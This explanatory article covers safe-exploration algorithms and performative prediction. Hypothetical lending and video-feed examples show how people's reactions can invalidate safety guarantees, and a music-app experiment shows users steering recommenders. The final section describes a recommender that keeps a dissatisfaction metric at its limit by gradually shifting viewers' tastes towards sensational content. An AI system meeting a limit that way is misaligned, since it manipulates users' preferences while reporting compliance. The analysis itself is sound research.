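# Safe exploration when users and institutions adapt to the exploring AI

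## What is safe exploration, and what does it mean for the world to react?

Safe exploration is a branch of machine learning that studies how systems can learn by trial and error without causing harm in the process. Trial and error is harmless in a simulator, but it can harm people when a hospital adjusts a treatment, a robot works near people or a bank experiments with its lending rule. Safe exploration methods keep the system within a stated limit, with high probability, from the first trial to the last, even though it is not known at the start which actions are within it. The safety boundary separates the actions that meet the limit from those that break it.

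Most of these methods assume that the system can discover the safety boundary but cannot move it. Research on performativity starts from the observation that people and institutions respond to the rules and models applied to them, so deploying a model changes the data its owner will use to judge it. The two literatures developed separately and use different vocabularies. A bank deciding whom to lend to can illustrate both.

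### How a system can explore without breaking a limit

Suppose the bank approves every applicant whose credit score reaches a cut-off, and must keep the share of borrowers who repay at 95% or more. It wants to lend to more people. It knows that its current cut-off of 700 is safe, but not what the repayment rate would be at lower cut-offs.

SafeOpt, an algorithm that much of the field builds on, solves problems of this kind. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) defines the problem using an unknown function f, which gives the value of each possible decision, and a threshold h below which the value must never fall. The system can measure f only with noise. It also receives a "seed set" of decisions already known to be safe, because otherwise it could not safely choose its first decision.

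Two assumptions let it learn about decisions it has not tried. The first is that f is smooth enough for a Gaussian process to describe it. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives every decision x an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near decisions already tried and large far from them. The second assumption is a known bound K on how steeply f can change, so two decisions at distance d can differ in value by at most K·d. Each round has four steps.

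1. *Confidence bounds.* For each decision the algorithm forms an interval, μ(x) plus or minus a multiple of σ(x), wide enough that the true value lies inside it with high probability in every round. It intersects this interval with all the earlier ones for the same decision. The bottom of the result is the lower bound ℓ(x).
2. *Growth of the safe set.* The safe set holds the decisions that the system is currently confident lie inside the safety boundary. A new decision x′ joins it if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − K·d(x, x′) ≥ h. In words, even if x is as bad as the data allow, and f falls as steeply as it can on the way to x′, the value at x′ is still acceptable.
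3. *Candidates.* Within the safe set the algorithm marks the decisions that might be the best one ("maximisers") and the decisions whose measurement might enlarge the set ("expanders").
4. *Trial.* It tries whichever marked decision has the widest interval, records the result and begins again.

Suppose the bank's lower bound on the repayment rate at 700 is 97%, and the rate cannot fall by more than 0.1 percentage points for each point the score drops. Every cut-off down to 680 is then safe. If lending at 680 raises the lower bound there to 96%, the bank can add cut-offs down to 670 to the safe set before trying any of them.

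Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, every decision SafeOpt tries meets the threshold, and after a finite number of rounds it identifies a decision within a chosen margin of the best one it could safely reach. If a better region lies beyond a stretch of unsafe decisions, SafeOpt will not find it, and neither will any other method that respects the threshold and knows no more about f.

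In many problems, each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken. The standard model for these is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward and a cost for each step. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, in each state. The task is to find the policy π that maximises the expected total reward, V_r(π), while keeping the expected total cost, V_c(π), within a budget d. In both totals, later steps usually count for less than earlier ones. This is the most common version, but *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven, some of which limit the cost at every step or require the total cost to stay within budget with certainty, not just on average.

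SafeOpt certifies one decision at a time. Current methods certify whole policies, and the strictest cover every policy the system runs for any purpose. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, late 2026) presents an example, ZO-LBPG, designed for training language models to be helpful while meeting limits on harmful output. The usual "primal-dual" methods for this problem attach a penalty to each limit and raise the penalty after a violation. They tend to end up within the limits, but can violate them many times during training.

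ZO-LBPG starts with a policy known to meet every limit by some margin, and tracks how much margin is left. At each update, it estimates the margins from human judgements and subtracts an allowance for error. It adds the logarithm of each margin to its objective. This term drops steeply as the margin nears zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. ZO-LBPG then shortens its step until no margin can shrink by more than half in one update. To find which direction improves the policy, it must also run slightly altered copies, which have to be safe too. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the method runs over T updates keeps a positive margin, including the altered copies. A guarantee that covers every policy deployed during learning, not only the last one, provides anytime safety.

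In a small synthetic problem, Chen and colleagues found that 66.6% of the policies a primal-dual method passed through broke a limit, rising to 68.9% when the feedback was noisier. None of ZO-LBPG's policies did. On a language model with three billion parameters, the primal-dual method was over a limit 43.5% of the time by the estimated margins, and ZO-LBPG again never was. ZO-LBPG's caution limited its gain in helpfulness score, which rose from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94. The language-model test was modest, since only eight parameters in the model were trainable.

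### How a deployed rule changes its own data

The idea that a prediction can change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change economic behaviour and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer in 1954. They showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast comes true even after publication. Predictions can fulfil themselves, as when a video service predicts that a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to watch it. They can also defeat themselves, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and crowd onto it.

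*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. Its opening example is a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework's definitions apply to any deployed policy a, such as a model or a threshold.

**The distribution map** D assigns to each policy the distribution of data that follows from deploying it. D(700) describes the applicants and repayments that the bank will see if it lends at a cut-off of 700. In the basic framework, the same policy always leads to the same distribution, whatever policies came before it. D(a) therefore describes people only after they have finished adjusting to policy a.

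**Sensitivity** is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the policy. A map has sensitivity γ if, for every pair of policies,

distance between D(a) and D(a′) ≤ γ · |a − a′|.

If γ is zero, nobody reacts. Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions as the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein distance). Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, use the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any single event (total variation), and write L for the sensitivity.

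Their lending example shows what determines the sensitivity. Scores run from 0 to 1, and receiving a loan changes a person's probability of default by λ. Moving the cut-off affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. If the density of applicants never exceeds B, the sensitivity is at most L = λB. For instance, if λ = 0.1 and B = 3, then L = 0.3, and moving the cut-off by 0.05 changes the probability of any event by at most 1.5 percentage points. A bank can therefore face a strong reaction either because loans greatly change people's probability of default or because many applicants have scores near the cut-off.

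**The two-argument risk** separates the policy that people have adjusted to from the policy under evaluation:

R(a′, a) = the expected loss of policy a on data drawn from D(a′).

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses R(a, b) for the loss from a cut-off of b among people who still behave as they did when the cut-off was a. If the loss counts defaults, R(700, 680) is the default rate at a cut-off of 680 before borrowers react to the change from 700. Data gathered at 700 can at best be used to estimate this rate. Once borrowers have adjusted, the default rate will be R(680, 680), and the difference between the two rates is the effect of their reaction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude from this that a model's owner can reduce its losses in two ways: learning, which for the bank means choosing better among the applicants it has, and steering, which means changing the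 applicants.

A policy a is **performatively stable** if it is optimal for the data that its own deployment produces, meaning that no other policy b makes R(a, b) smaller than R(a, a). If a bank uses a stable rule and refits it to the resulting borrower data, it gets the same rule back.

**A performatively optimal policy** has the lowest risk when each policy is judged after people have reacted to it, so it minimises R(a, a) over all a. A bank using an optimal rule would do worse if it switched to any other rule and borrowers adjusted to the change.

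Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin, and the example also applies to lending. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of borrowers, marked X = +1 and X = −1. It predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, where θ measures how far apart it rates the groups, and its loss is the squared error of the prediction. Interest rates follow the predictions, so the true probability of default is ½ + μX + γθX. Take μ = 0.2 and γ = 0.2. A bank that starts at θ = 0 and keeps refitting moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − γ) = 0.25. The optimal value, μ/(1 − 2γ) or about 0.33, gives a slightly lower average loss, 0.183 against 0.188, because overstating the difference between the groups drives them further apart and makes defaults easier to predict. It also raises defaults in the riskier group from 75%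 to nearly 77%. This value is optimal for the loss function the bank has chosen, and borrowers may have reason to prefer a different one.

Refitting to fresh data is what most organisations do when a model goes stale, so it matters whether the process settles down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

γβ/m < 1,

where β bounds how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and m is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the model's parameters. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to a unique stable policy at least by the factor γβ/m. In the two-group example β/m is 1, so the factor is 0.2, and the distances from 0.25 do run 0.25, 0.05, 0.01, 0.002. A curved loss pulls the model towards one answer while the reaction moves the answer, and retraining settles when the pull is the stronger of the two.

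Outside this condition, retraining can fail completely. If outcomes flip when the model crosses a threshold, retraining can alternate between two values forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a real example of an abrupt change in outcomes. In Wisconsin public schools, a student's chance of graduating changes sharply at the predicted score below which the school steps in to help. Other search methods can't always replace retraining either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable policy is PPAD-hard even when γβ/m is only just above 1, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the learner pick at random among several models, and they show that a suitable mixture is stable for any distribution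 map. However, their guarantee applies to the average over the mixture, so it does not ensure that every deployed policy stays within a safety limit.

A policy can be stable without being safe. Stability means that the data give the owner no reason to change the policy, which can be true even when a bank's default rate is far above its limit. When the reaction is weak, stable and optimal policies are close together, and Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance by a multiple of γ/m. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which γ is between half the critical value and the critical value. Retraining then converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the policy with the highest risk.

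### Three kinds of reaction

The distribution map shows that the data change, but not why. The reason matters for safety because different reactions cause errors in different parts of the calculation.

*People game the rule.* Here a person changes the information the system receives without changing the underlying facts. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, applicants adjust their recorded features to look safer, but their true likelihood of default stays the same. Larger adjustments are harder to make, and the easier adjustment is overall, the higher the sensitivity. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the medical example of a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients receive follow-up care and may exaggerate symptoms at discharge. Research on gaming usually derives people's behaviour from what they want, whereas performative prediction, as the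 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes, assumes only that the response is smooth. Some users, called strategic users, look further ahead and act to change what the system will do later.

*The system changes people.* The system's decisions can change the outcomes it predicts, even if nobody intends this. The borrower charged a high interest rate really does become more likely to default. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return, which prompts care that keeps them at home. The other predicts death, which can lead doctors to withdraw treatment and so cause the death. Better detection of false applications protects a bank against gaming, but it doesn't prevent a loan from making an honest borrower poorer.

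*Institutions change the rules.* A regulator who sees the bank lending more freely may lower the default rate that it permits. A cut-off that was lawful in spring can then be unlawful in autumn, even though the borrowers and their behaviour have not changed. The first two kinds of reaction change the left-hand side of R(a, a) ≤ α, where α is the limit. This kind changes the right-hand side to α(a), a limit that depends on the policy. Researchers on performativity have written little about it. None of the six types of feedback loop that Fybish and Susnjak list involves a change in the limit. Wachi and colleagues include limits that vary over time, such as a speed limit that changes during a drive, but the schedule of limits is given as part of the problem and does not depend on how anyone drives.

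All three differ from drift, which is change that the system did not cause. For example, an ageing population alters a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model. The distinction matters in practice because a system can avoid a reaction by leaving its policy unchanged, but doing so does not prevent drift.

### What safe exploration takes for granted

SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so the lower bound on a decision never falls and the safe set never shrinks. This is sound if f is fixed, because old evidence about it remains valid. Later methods apply the same reasoning to more complicated objects. SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), learns how its environment behaves and switches to a cautious fallback policy whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the rest, would exceed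 the budget. It also intersects what it has learned across episodes, so a model of the environment that the data have once ruled out stays ruled out. ZO-LBPG estimates its margins afresh at every update, but its step is safe only if the judgements it has just collected also apply to the policy it is about to run.

The experiments could not have exposed problems that arise when people adapt to the algorithm. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations by replaying stored ratings. The algorithm could choose only films that the user had already rated, so its recommendations could not change anyone's taste. In Chen and colleagues' language-model test, fixed scoring models replaced the human judges. Wendl and colleagues used a real remote-controlled race car, but the obstacles were three tyres, which could not adapt to how it drove.

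In principle, a constrained Markov decision process can represent a reaction, since its states could include what borrowers believe and intend. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that any performative problem fits into reinforcement learning in this way, but loses the structure that makes it tractable. The bank would also need to observe or infer those beliefs and intentions before it could certify a cut-off. In practice, the methods leave them out and assume that an action found safe stays safe. In the notation above, they assume that R(a′, a) is the same for every a′ and that the limit α is the same for every a. If either assumption fails, a cut-off that the bank certified on earlier borrowers can break the limit once borrowers or regulators have adjusted to it.

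## How does a reaction break a safety guarantee?

Suppose a lender controls how freely it approves loans with a single number a, from 0 for its strictest rule to 1 for its loosest. The two-argument risk, here the share of loans that default, is

R(a′, a) = 0.10a + 0.06a′,

and the limit is 0.08. These figures are hypothetical. The term 0.10a is the direct effect of looser approval, which lets in weaker applicants. The term 0.06a′ is the reaction: borrowers who are used to easy credit at level a′ take on more debt elsewhere and default more often.

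The lender starts at a = 0. Suppose credit-bureau records on the applicants it rejected let it work out exactly what the default rate would be at any other level. It finds that R(0, a) = 0.10a, so the loosest level within the limit is 0.8. When it deploys 0.8, the default rate is at first 0.08, as predicted, but rises to 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.128 once borrowers have adjusted. After full adjustment to any level, the rate is R(a, a) = 0.16a, so the real safety boundary is a = 0.5. The lender's estimate was exact for the original population, but its decision to deploy 0.8 changed that population.

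### Where the reaction enters the proof

The safety part of SafeOpt's theorem is proved by induction. The starting decisions are assumed to be safe, and a new decision that passes the enlargement test is safe if the decision it was judged from is safe, so the algorithm never tries an unsafe decision. The proof relies on three assumptions, each of which a reaction can make false: the confidence intervals contain the true values, K bounds the steepness of f, and the starting decisions are safe.

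**Old data describe people who have since changed.** Sui and colleagues' proof that the intervals contain the true values assumes that measurement errors average zero whatever has happened before. If borrowers respond to the bank's rule, the errors depend on the rules it used earlier, and the assumption fails. Suppose the bank in the previous section measures repayment at one cut-off 30 times and gets 97%, then 10 more times after borrowers have adjusted and gets 93%. The Gaussian process gives all 40 readings the same weight, so its estimate is close to their average, 96%. That is above the required 95%, although the current rate is 93%.

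The algorithm's confidence interval does not widen when the new readings conflict with the old ones. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the standard deviation depends on where the measurements were taken and how noisy they are assumed to be, but not on the measured values. Ten readings that contradict the first 30 therefore narrow the interval just as much as ten that agree. SafeOpt also keeps the highest lower bound it has ever computed, and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) deliberately does the same even if uncertainty grows.

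People may also leave, and then the new data don't describe them. Raab (2024), in *Machine Learning and the Multiagent Alignment Problem*, models a recommendation service whose users quit when its quality for their group falls too low. The service keeps optimising for the users it has, which favours the larger group, drives out more of the smaller one, and skews the next round of data further. The total loss therefore rises, even though every update looked like an improvement when measured on the current data.

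**The enlargement step extrapolates from the old population.** The lender's default rate rises by 0.10 per unit of a among borrowers used to a = 0, but by 0.16 among borrowers who adjust to each level. A steepness bound of 0.10 certifies every level up to 0.8, while a bound of 0.16 would certify levels only up to 0.5. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) prove the general version in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*. If the loss changes by at most L_a per unit of change in the policy and L_z per unit of change in the data, and the distribution map has sensitivity γ, then the risk after adjustment changes by at most L_a + γL_z per unit of change in the policy. A bound K taken from a population that is not reacting includes only the L_a term.

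Searching for better policies makes this worse, because the lender picks the loosest level that passes its test. Its estimate is too low by 0.06a, so that level has the largest error of all those that pass.

The same lemma shows that SafeOpt's guarantee would hold if the lender waited after each trial until borrowers had fully adjusted, and used only the measurements taken then. The lender would be measuring R(a, a), which is a fixed function of a, so the original proof would apply with K set to at least 0.16. The lender would have to know that K must include the reaction, and to wait for as long as borrowers take to change their habits.

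Waiting for the default rate to settle between steps can keep the lender within its limit. Suppose the lender follows a simplified form of the ZO-LBPG rule from Chen and colleagues, under which no step may use more than half of the remaining margin. At a = 0 the margin is 0.08, so the lender may move to a = 0.4, where the direct effect uses 0.04. If it then waits, the default rate settles at 0.064, still within the limit, because the unused half of the margin covers the reaction. The next step, to 0.48, is also safe. If the lender doesn't wait, it sees a margin of 0.04 at a = 0.4 and moves to 0.6, then sees 0.02 and moves to 0.7. Each step looks safe, but the default rate will eventually settle at 0.112, above the limit.

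Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) call these two situations slow and rapid deployment in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. Estimates of a drug's efficacy change slowly because each update needs a clinical trial, so patients and doctors can adjust between updates. Forecasts of road congestion change so quickly that drivers may still be responding to an earlier forecast.

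**The fallback may no longer be safe when the system needs it.** Many methods rely on a fallback policy that they can always return to. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), data from a safe reference policy determine how far a new policy may depart from it. If people change, both the reference policy and its data go out of date. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that methods with a safe fallback generally achieve zero violations by assuming that the fallback meets the safety limit by a known margin.

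Suppose the lender's fallback is a = 0.4. With borrowers who are used to that level, the default rate is 0.064, which leaves slack of 0.016 below the limit. The lender then tries 0.8, borrowers adjust, and the rate climbs to 0.128, so the lender retreats to 0.4. The rate is now R(0.8, 0.4) = 0.04 + 0.048 = 0.088, which is still over the limit of 0.08, and it stays there until borrowers begin to adjust back. The slack was measured correctly for borrowers used to 0.4, but these borrowers are used to 0.8. To be safe at the moment of retreat, the fallback would have to be 0.32 or lower.

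### Recalibrating after each deployment

An obvious remedy is to keep the data fresh. After each deployment the lender waits for borrowers to adjust, discards its old data, and picks the loosest level that meets the limit for the borrowers it now has. Raab treats the general version, in which a learner repeatedly minimises its loss subject to a constraint on the current data, as a standard baseline. For the lender it means solving 0.10·a(next) + 0.06a = 0.08, which gives

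a(next) = 0.8 − 0.6a.

| Deployment | Level a | Default rate before borrowers adjust | Default rate after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.539 | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.477 | 0.080 | 0.076 |

The levels converge to 0.5, and each deployment is 40% closer to it than the last. But they alternate between the two sides of 0.5, so every odd-numbered deployment breaks the limit. The violations get smaller but never stop. Over the first ten deployments, the mean default rate after adjustment is about 0.083, which doesn't show that five of the ten exceeded 0.08.

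Testing each rule when it goes live does not help either, because the violation appears only later. Just after each change, the default rate is exactly 0.08 by construction.

The same thing happens in simulations with agents that adapt. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of an update into the change if the world stays the same and the further change once the world responds. These correspond to the lender's two terms. The experiment used Leduc poker, a small card game used in research. Of the updates that a quick test had scored as improvements, 2.5% made the player worse when opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7% did when opponents had eight. A short trial can therefore approve updates that a longer one would reject. The size of the effect may not carry over to lending, because poker opponents profit from a player's mistakes and most borrowers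 do not profit from a lender's. The experiment also measured winnings, not compliance with a safety limit.

The lender's recalibration converges only because the borrowers' reaction is weaker than the direct effect of the lender's choice. If the reaction coefficient rises from 0.06 to 0.12, the rule becomes a(next) = 0.8 − 1.2a, with negative results replaced by 0. The lender again starts at 0.8, and the default rate rises to 0.176. No level now meets the limit, since these borrowers default at a rate of 0.096 even at a = 0. The lender drops to 0, the borrowers return to their old habits, and the data look as they did on the first day, so the lender chooses 0.8 again. It alternates between 0.8 and 0 forever, although any constant level up to about 0.36 would have been safe.

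Recalibration can therefore converge without being safe along the way. It converges to the real boundary if the reaction coefficient r is between 0 and 0.10, but the first deployment leads to a default rate of 0.08 + 0.8r, which breaks the limit for every positive r. Faster convergence makes the later violations smaller but can't prevent the first one. The lender could prevent it by adding a guard term to its test to account for the reaction, but it would then need some bound on r before it began.

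The set of permitted decisions depends on the decision itself. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) accounts for this by defining a solution as a decision that is the best within the feasible set it induces. For example, when borrowers are used to level a′, the lender may choose any level up to 0.8 − 0.6a′. At a′ = 0, the lender may choose 0.8, but once borrowers are used to 0.8, only levels up to 0.32 are permitted. Only 0.5 is still the loosest permitted level once borrowers are used to it.

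### When the reaction lowers the risk

A reaction can also help the lender. A borrower who gets a loan may use it to buy a car and keep a better job, which makes her less likely to default. Suppose r is −0.02, so that R(a′, a) = 0.10a − 0.02a′. The lender calibrated at a = 0 still chooses 0.8, but the default rate falls to 0.064 as borrowers adjust. Every level up to 1 is safe once borrowers have adjusted to it. A lender that never recalibrates stays at 0.8 and keeps rejecting applicants it could accept within its limit. One that keeps recalibrating moves to 0.96, then 0.992, and approaches 1 without violating the limit.

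Tsoy and colleagues find a similar asymmetry for forecasts. In their model, people's response to a published forecast moves the probability of the event either towards the forecast, as with the placebo effect, or away from it, as with forecasts of road congestion. A forecaster might ignore this response and announce the 70% chance that held before publication. If the response moves the probability towards the forecast, the chance stays at 70%, however strong the response is. If the response moves it away with a strength of 0.4 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, the chance falls to 54%.

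Sensitivity, as performative prediction defines it, measures how far the data move but not in which direction, so it does not distinguish these cases. Reaction coefficients of 0.02 and −0.02 represent equally strong reactions, but the first makes the lender's initial choice unsafe and the second makes it too cautious. Data gathered at a = 0 cannot distinguish the cases either. The lender sees R(0, a) = 0.10a and chooses 0.8 whether r is 0.06, 0.12 or −0.02, but the eventual default rate is 0.128, 0.176 or 0.064, respectively.

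### What the authors of these methods concede

Raab calls a fixed data distribution "the tacit assumption" of standard machine learning, and points out that a model that satisfies a constraint on its training distribution may violate it on the distribution it meets in use. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) presents a method for planning which of a series of successively trained models to deploy, and when, while limiting the expected number of updates that make things worse. It explicitly assumes that the plan changes which model is in use but not the distribution of the training data. A lender whose borrowers respond to its rule could not rely on this assumption, because the data for its next model would depend on which model it had deployed.

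Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, present a method for finding the best option that meets initially unknown constraints. They warn that if the constraints vary over time, the algorithm could behave unexpectedly and cause harm, for example in bidding for online advertisements, and they advise users to monitor many short-term and long-term metrics. They discuss changing environments in general and do not single out changes that the algorithm causes, though rival bidders have good reason to respond to its bids. The method also guarantees less than SafeOpt, because it may try unsafe options while it learns. Camilleri and colleagues leave safety during exploration as an open problem.

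Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that people will react to a model, and look for the model with the lowest risk after they do. The reaction can rarely be studied offline, so their learner has to deploy models to real people to observe it, and they name the effect on those people's welfare as an important limitation. Their bandit algorithm can rule out some bad models without deploying anything similar, but they still consider safe-exploration constraints crucial in practice. The algorithm also needs to know the sensitivity in advance, which they acknowledge is generally unknown. The lender gets its first direct evidence of whether r is 0.06 or −0.02 from the defaults that follow a change in its rule.

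## What happens when users adapt to a system that learns from them?

Defaulting on a loan is costly, so few borrowers do it to send the lender a signal. Clicking, rating or complaining takes almost no effort, and many users of online services know that the service learns from these actions. They can change the feedback they give without changing what they want, in which case a safety test based on that feedback measures their preferences incorrectly. The service can also change what users want. A policy they would once have rejected may then pass the test, even if the test measures their current preferences correctly.

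### Users who steer their recommendations

For *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues interviewed 40 people about recommendations from services such as Netflix and Amazon. The interviewees had working theories of how the services learn, and described changing their behaviour to get the results they wanted. However, interviews can't show how large these changes are.

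Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, measured this adaptation in an experiment. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people online. After excluding participants for technical problems, failed attention checks and extreme values, they analyzed data from 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so participants' actions did not affect its choices. Any systematic difference between groups therefore had to come from what the researchers told each group.

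Half the participants learned at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The others learned only that the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a control group neither.

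Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, about three more than the control group, and those who heard about listening time rated 6.4, about three fewer than the control group. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not. They also skipped songs in the first five seconds 3.0 more times, clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times, and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song.

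Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the message about listening time reduced ratings even though it didn't mention ratings, and that expecting recommendations increased clicks on controls that nobody had mentioned. This reply works well for those two effects, but less well for the extra ratings among people who had just heard that ratings mattered. If people act strategically, information about the algorithm should also matter more to those who expect something from it, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants brought habits from services like Spotify. It is also possible that the promise of recommendations just made people more attentive.

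A survey afterwards asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on the platforms they normally used. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% described none, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the free-text answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

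The individual answers show that a rating can misrepresent what a user likes. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Another sometimes avoids giving a thumbs-up to songs they like, so that similar ones don't fill their feed. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts.

### Why old data mispredict the effect of a change

The experiment tests a model from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023). In each round, a platform proposes something, such as a film, and the user responds, for example by clicking on it or ignoring it. A naive user always chooses the response with the highest immediate payoff, so her behaviour is the same under every algorithm. A strategic user works out what the platform will eventually believe about her if she behaves in a certain way. She chooses the behaviour with the highest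 long-run payoff, after subtracting the effort of departing from her naive responses, so her behaviour depends on the algorithm.

Suppose a film service sorts viewers into those who watch horror, those who watch comedy and those who watch both. One viewer loves horror and likes a few comedies. If she clicks on those comedies, the service will put her in the third group and fill half her feed with comedies, most of which she dislikes. So she ignores even the comedies she would enjoy. This also benefits the service, because she clicks on more of what it shows her.

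The service can go wrong when it uses her data to evaluate a change. Suppose it considers reducing toxic content, which includes many horror films she likes. Its records show that she never clicks on comedies, so it predicts that clicks will fall. But she may switch to comedies once they become the better choice, and clicks may rise. Cen and colleagues prove that in some cases the service correctly predicts its results under the current algorithm but wrongly predicts whether a change will raise or lower them.

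They also prove, more generally, that a new algorithm can be arbitrarily close to the current one and still lead a strategic user to behave quite differently, because a small change can make her switch from one pattern of behaviour to another. SafeOpt's steepness bound K and the sensitivity γ both depend on small changes in policy having small effects. With such a user, there may be no finite bound. The proof uses user payoffs and a new algorithm chosen to make the prediction fail, so it doesn't show that such users are common. In a large population, people would probably switch at different points, making the average response smoother than any individual's.

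### How steering misplaces the safety boundary

A hypothetical video service shows how these effects can mislead a system that is learning a limit. Let a be the share of sensational videos in the feed, and suppose 0.10a of all videos shown upset the viewer. The limit on upsetting videos is 5%, so the real safety boundary is a = 0.5. The service can't observe whether a viewer is upset, so it counts clicks on a "not interested" button.

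If upset viewers always click the button and nobody else does, the service finds the right boundary. But viewers who know that the button changes their feed may also click it on harmless videos they are tired of. If they click it on 2% of the harmless videos, the recorded rate reaches 5% at a ≈ 0.31, and the service stops well short of the real boundary.

Suppose the service announces that it will learn mainly from watch time. In the music experiment, participants who heard this kind of message rated 45% fewer songs than those who heard that ratings mattered. If complaints fall by the same proportion, the recorded rate is only 0.055a. The service will treat every level up to 0.91 as safe, although at that level 9.1% of videos upset the viewer. More data would not correct either error, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

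The service could switch to a signal that users don't yet manipulate. Cen and colleagues warn that users will learn about that signal too, and that the resulting contest erodes trust. They recommend giving users less reason to steer, for instance by letting them choose between algorithms or give feedback directly. The video service might promise to use complaints only for its safety record, not to choose videos. Viewers would then have no reason to complain about harmless videos, but they would also have less reason to complain at all.

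### Which users can steer

Users need foresight to steer the service, so the service can learn more about some users than others from its data. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to open a recommendation but impulsively how long to stay. The algorithm maximises the time she spends. Of the two kinds of content, the tempting kind holds her longer but is worth less to her. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which the users first commit to a strategy and the algorithm then responds as well as it can.

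A user can steer the algorithm by refusing tempting content, but she gives up a small reward each time she refuses. Suppose that users like her are so outnumbered that the algorithm begins with tempting content whatever they do. She will then refuse it only if

H > r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where H is the number of future recommendations she effectively takes into account, r_b is the value to her of the better content and r_a is the value of the tempting content. If these values are 10 and 8, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If they are 10 and 9.5, she must look more than 20 ahead. A less patient user accepts everything, and the algorithm goes on recommending what holds her attention. A service that looked for refusals or complaints would find none from her, even though she would be better off with different content.

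A button for expressing disinterest can help even if the user loses something by pressing it. Suppose the better content is worth 10 to her and the tempting content is worth 8, but the tempting content holds her twice as long. If she loses 1 on the same scale by pressing the button, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. These results are theoretical, and they assume that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm is given their strategies.

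### Meeting a limit by changing what users want

Suppose now that the video service knows exactly what its viewers want. Let w be the share of sensational videos they want and a the share they get. The percentage of viewers who are dissatisfied is 20 times the gap between the two, so a 5% limit on dissatisfaction allows a gap of 0.25. At the start, w is 0.20. Each month, viewers' taste moves halfway towards what they have been watching, and the service then raises a as far as the limit allows. These figures are again hypothetical.

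| Month | Share viewers want | Share they get | Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied if tastes had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.700 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.825 | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 3.5% | 16.0% |

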